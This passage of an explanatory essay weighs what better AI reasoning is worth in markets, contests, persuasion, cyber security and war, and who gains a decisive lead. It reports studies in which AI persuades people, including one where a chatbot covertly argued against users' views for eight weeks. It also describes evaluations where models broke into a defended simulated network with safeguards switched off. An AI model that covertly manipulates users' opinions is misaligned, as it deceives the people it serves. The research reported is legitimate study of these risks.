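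Suppose the less reliable model costs $0.14 per task and the more reliable one $6.95, as Ember and Wonder do. If each failure takes $100 of somebody's time to fix, the cheap model costs about $40 per task in total and the expensive one about $12. If a failure takes only $10 to fix, the cheap model costs less, at about $4 against $7. In this example the expensive model is cheaper overall once a failure costs more than about $20. A mistake that takes a lawyer a few minutes to fix might cost that much, but a mistake in sorting holiday photos never would.

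There is some direct evidence that reliability separates the best models. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models three times on each of 161 tasks that involve interpreting scientific images. The models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64% because it got 103 tasks right all three times.

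Reliability and reasoning overlap, since a model that understands a problem better also makes fewer mistakes. But a model can gain a lot of market value by following good habits more consistently, such as checking its work, without solving anything that people can't.

Market prices can also understate the value of superhuman reasoning, because competition can lower a model's price much more than its usefulness. The price of a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues, because rivals learned to offer the same thing.

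## How much advantage does better reasoning give in contests between rivals?

Market prices also leave out what better reasoning is worth to someone who wants to beat a rival. A bakery that makes 10% more bread has 10% more to sell, whatever other bakeries do, but a sprinter who runs 1% faster than everyone else wins the gold medal. Lawsuits, elections and wars are more like the race, because the result depends on how the two sides compare. A small edge can be very valuable to one side, but if both improve equally, neither becomes more likely to win.

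### The contest formula

Economists often model contests with a formula that Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study lobbying. If one side has strength x and the other has strength y, the first side's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{x^r}{x^r + y^r}$$

The number r measures how reliably the stronger side wins. When r is 0, both sides are equally likely to win. When r is very large, the stronger side nearly always wins, even if its lead is small.

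| How much stronger one side is | Chance of winning at r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 51% | 52% | 57% |
| 10% | 52% | 57% | 72% | 95% |
| 50% | 60% | 77% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Suppose two equally strong companies compete for a $100 million contract, so each can expect $50 million on average. If one uses AI to gain a 10% edge and r is 10, its expected winnings rise to $72 million and its rival's fall to $28 million. The company's entire $22 million gain comes from its rival. If the rival then buys the same AI, both are back at $50 million, minus what they paid for it. The customer still benefits if the AI improved both offers.

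A small edge in reasoning is worth more in a long series of similar contests than in a single jury trial. With a 10% edge and r = 1, a player wins 52% of single rounds, but about 68% of 101-round matches and about 93% of 1,001-round matches.

Few real contests have a measured value of r, and reasoning is only one part of a side's strength. The evidence from these contests is therefore mostly about where AI's advantage comes from.

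### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

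The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. AI also moved opinion 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21 pence.

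The AI's lead over human debaters seems to come from the length and speed of its replies rather than from better arguments. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI reply as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over debaters who had spent eight hours studying and practising against it fell from 4.1 points to zero.

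The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. AI's advantage in these experiments therefore came mostly from making more claims. The models tested did not win at human speed, though models that reason better might.

Each person in the experiments heard only one side. A voter who talked to a chatbot from each campaign might end up roughly where they started. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if rivals have equal access to AI, influence could pass to the companies that supply it, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Rivals might not have access to equally good models, though. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and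 xAI's Grok the least.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

When people use chatbots in everyday life, getting them to discuss a subject may be harder than winning the argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the topic could come up naturally. Support for a basic income of $1,500 a month moved by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

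Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, about 40% of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, so a more persuasive model would have made no difference to them.

The lasting effect of one conversation is probably smaller than 21 points, because Velez and colleagues measured the immediate effect. If it faded as much as in the other study, about 3 points would remain several months later. If a campaign had such a conversation with 2% of voters just before an election, even the full 21-point shift would move the total vote by only about 0.4 points, enough to decide only a very close race. Opinions about a well-known candidate would probably move less.

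Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't clearly beat trained people at forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The donation experiment hardly tests the prediction about persuasion, since giving away part of a £1 bonus is not much of a sacrifice.

### Cyber security

In the cyberattacks that investigators have seen, AI has mostly sped up attackers' work and lowered its cost. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports on a November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AI-assisted attacks had risen since September, but the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. The agency said standard precautions would prevent nearly everything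 it had seen.

Defenders can use AI as well. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said AI was helping people find and fix weaknesses faster than ever. But another NCSC official expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

The quality of reasoning seems to matter much more against a well-defended target. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protection and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*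 (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. The newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks.

This result looks like a very high r in the contest formula. The older model never succeeded and the next generation always did, so running the older model more often would probably not have helped.

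The test had no human defenders, though, who might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally keep the models from helping with attacks.

The results also suggest that a lead of several months could matter. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, and by November models could break into a well-defended one. A rival seven months behind could therefore still be limited to weak targets. AISI argues that the best closed models' lead over those anyone can download also gives defenders time to prepare before attackers have similar abilities without the safeguards.

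### Speed and information in war

The United States and Israel used AI heavily in the war they began against Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. They used Maven, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. Nearly nine months later, neither side had won conclusively, and Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

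Maven evidently let commanders deal with more targets. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The systems were not built to assess whether more strikes would bring victory. Better reasoning about that could have been worth more than thousands of extra targets, much as the choice of design mattered more than the speed of production in the ten-day project.

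On the first day, a strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Chennamkulath, the site had changed but the military had not updated its record of it (*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, 2026). An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly found that outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on the AI system all contributed (IBTimes UK, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

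A force that strikes faster makes more errors of this kind. If one record in a thousand is dangerously out of date, a force that strikes 50 targets a day will act on such a record about once every three weeks, and a force that strikes 1,000 will do so about once a day. A better reasoner might notice that a record was old, but someone would still have to look at the site again.

### Could better reasoning give a decisive lead?

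Some writers expect AI to give one group a lead large enough to dominate the world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that the chance of such a lead depends largely on how quickly AI improves. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks, perhaps because AI was doing the AI research, a rival a few months behind would have no time to catch up.

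Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks a lead of one to three years in AI could be as decisive as the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He expects AI to compress decades of military research into a few years, and suggests that better sensors could locate the submarines that now guarantee nuclear retaliation.

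Some discoveries would need little equipment. In the week of the Zero Energy results, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found a new way to attack mathematical problems used in encryption, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The company saw no immediate threat, but a country that could secretly read its rival's messages would know more in later negotiations and battles.

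The main evidence against a large advantage from better reasoning comes from the historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which argues that the side with greater productive resources usually won long wars between great powers. Germany had ballistic missiles and jet fighters by 1944 and still lost. A new weapon needs factories, fuel, trained crews and time for testing. Opponents also hide their plans and change them, which limits what even an excellent forecaster can work out.

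The two views differ in the following example. Suppose reasoning makes up 20% of a side's strength, and industry and logistics the other 80%. The parts combine with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, and r is 10. Both sides start with a strength of 1, and then one gets unlimited reasoning.

| Situation | Strength with unlimited reasoning | Rival's strength | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
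| Equal industry and logistics | 1.25 | 1 | 90% |
| Rival has twice the industry and logistics | 1.25 | 1.67 | 5% |
| Same rival, but new weapons double the value of everything the first side has | 2.5 | 1.67 | 98% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a decisive lead over a larger rival requires inventions that multiply the strength of existing forces. Kennedy's argument is strongest when such inventions arrive too late or in too small a quantity. A rival that sees them coming can also steal the model, copy the weapons or threaten to attack first. A decisive lead therefore seems more plausible in code-breaking and computer networks, where a discovery can be used almost at once, than where a country must first build thousands of machines.

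### When one broken link is enough

The weak links that limit AI's benefits may make harm easier. Jones argues that damaging a single link can do great harm. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution between them (σ) of 0.3. Making one task ten times as productive raises output by 5%, while making it a tenth as productive lowers output by 74%. An attacker may therefore need to be very good at only one skill, even though that skill would add little to production. The attacker can also choose where to attack. If a network has 100 possible ways in and each has an independent 1% chance of being open, there is a 63% chance that at least one is open.

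However, an attack is also a chain of steps. If it needs ten steps and each has a 90% chance of success, it works only about 35% of the time, and defenders can improve their odds by blocking any one step. The NCSC notes that the AI tools attackers use now are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future ones may be quieter. The physical limits that slow useful work also slow harm that requires equipment or materials.

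Backups reduce the damage from an attack, because a system that has a spare is no longer essential. If a bank can switch to a second payment system within an hour, an attacker who disables the first gains little. Maintaining the spare, installing updates and closing old accounts are mostly routine tasks, but many organizations have never had enough staff to do them all. Cheap AI that does them reliably could protect those organizations more than a brilliant security expert would.
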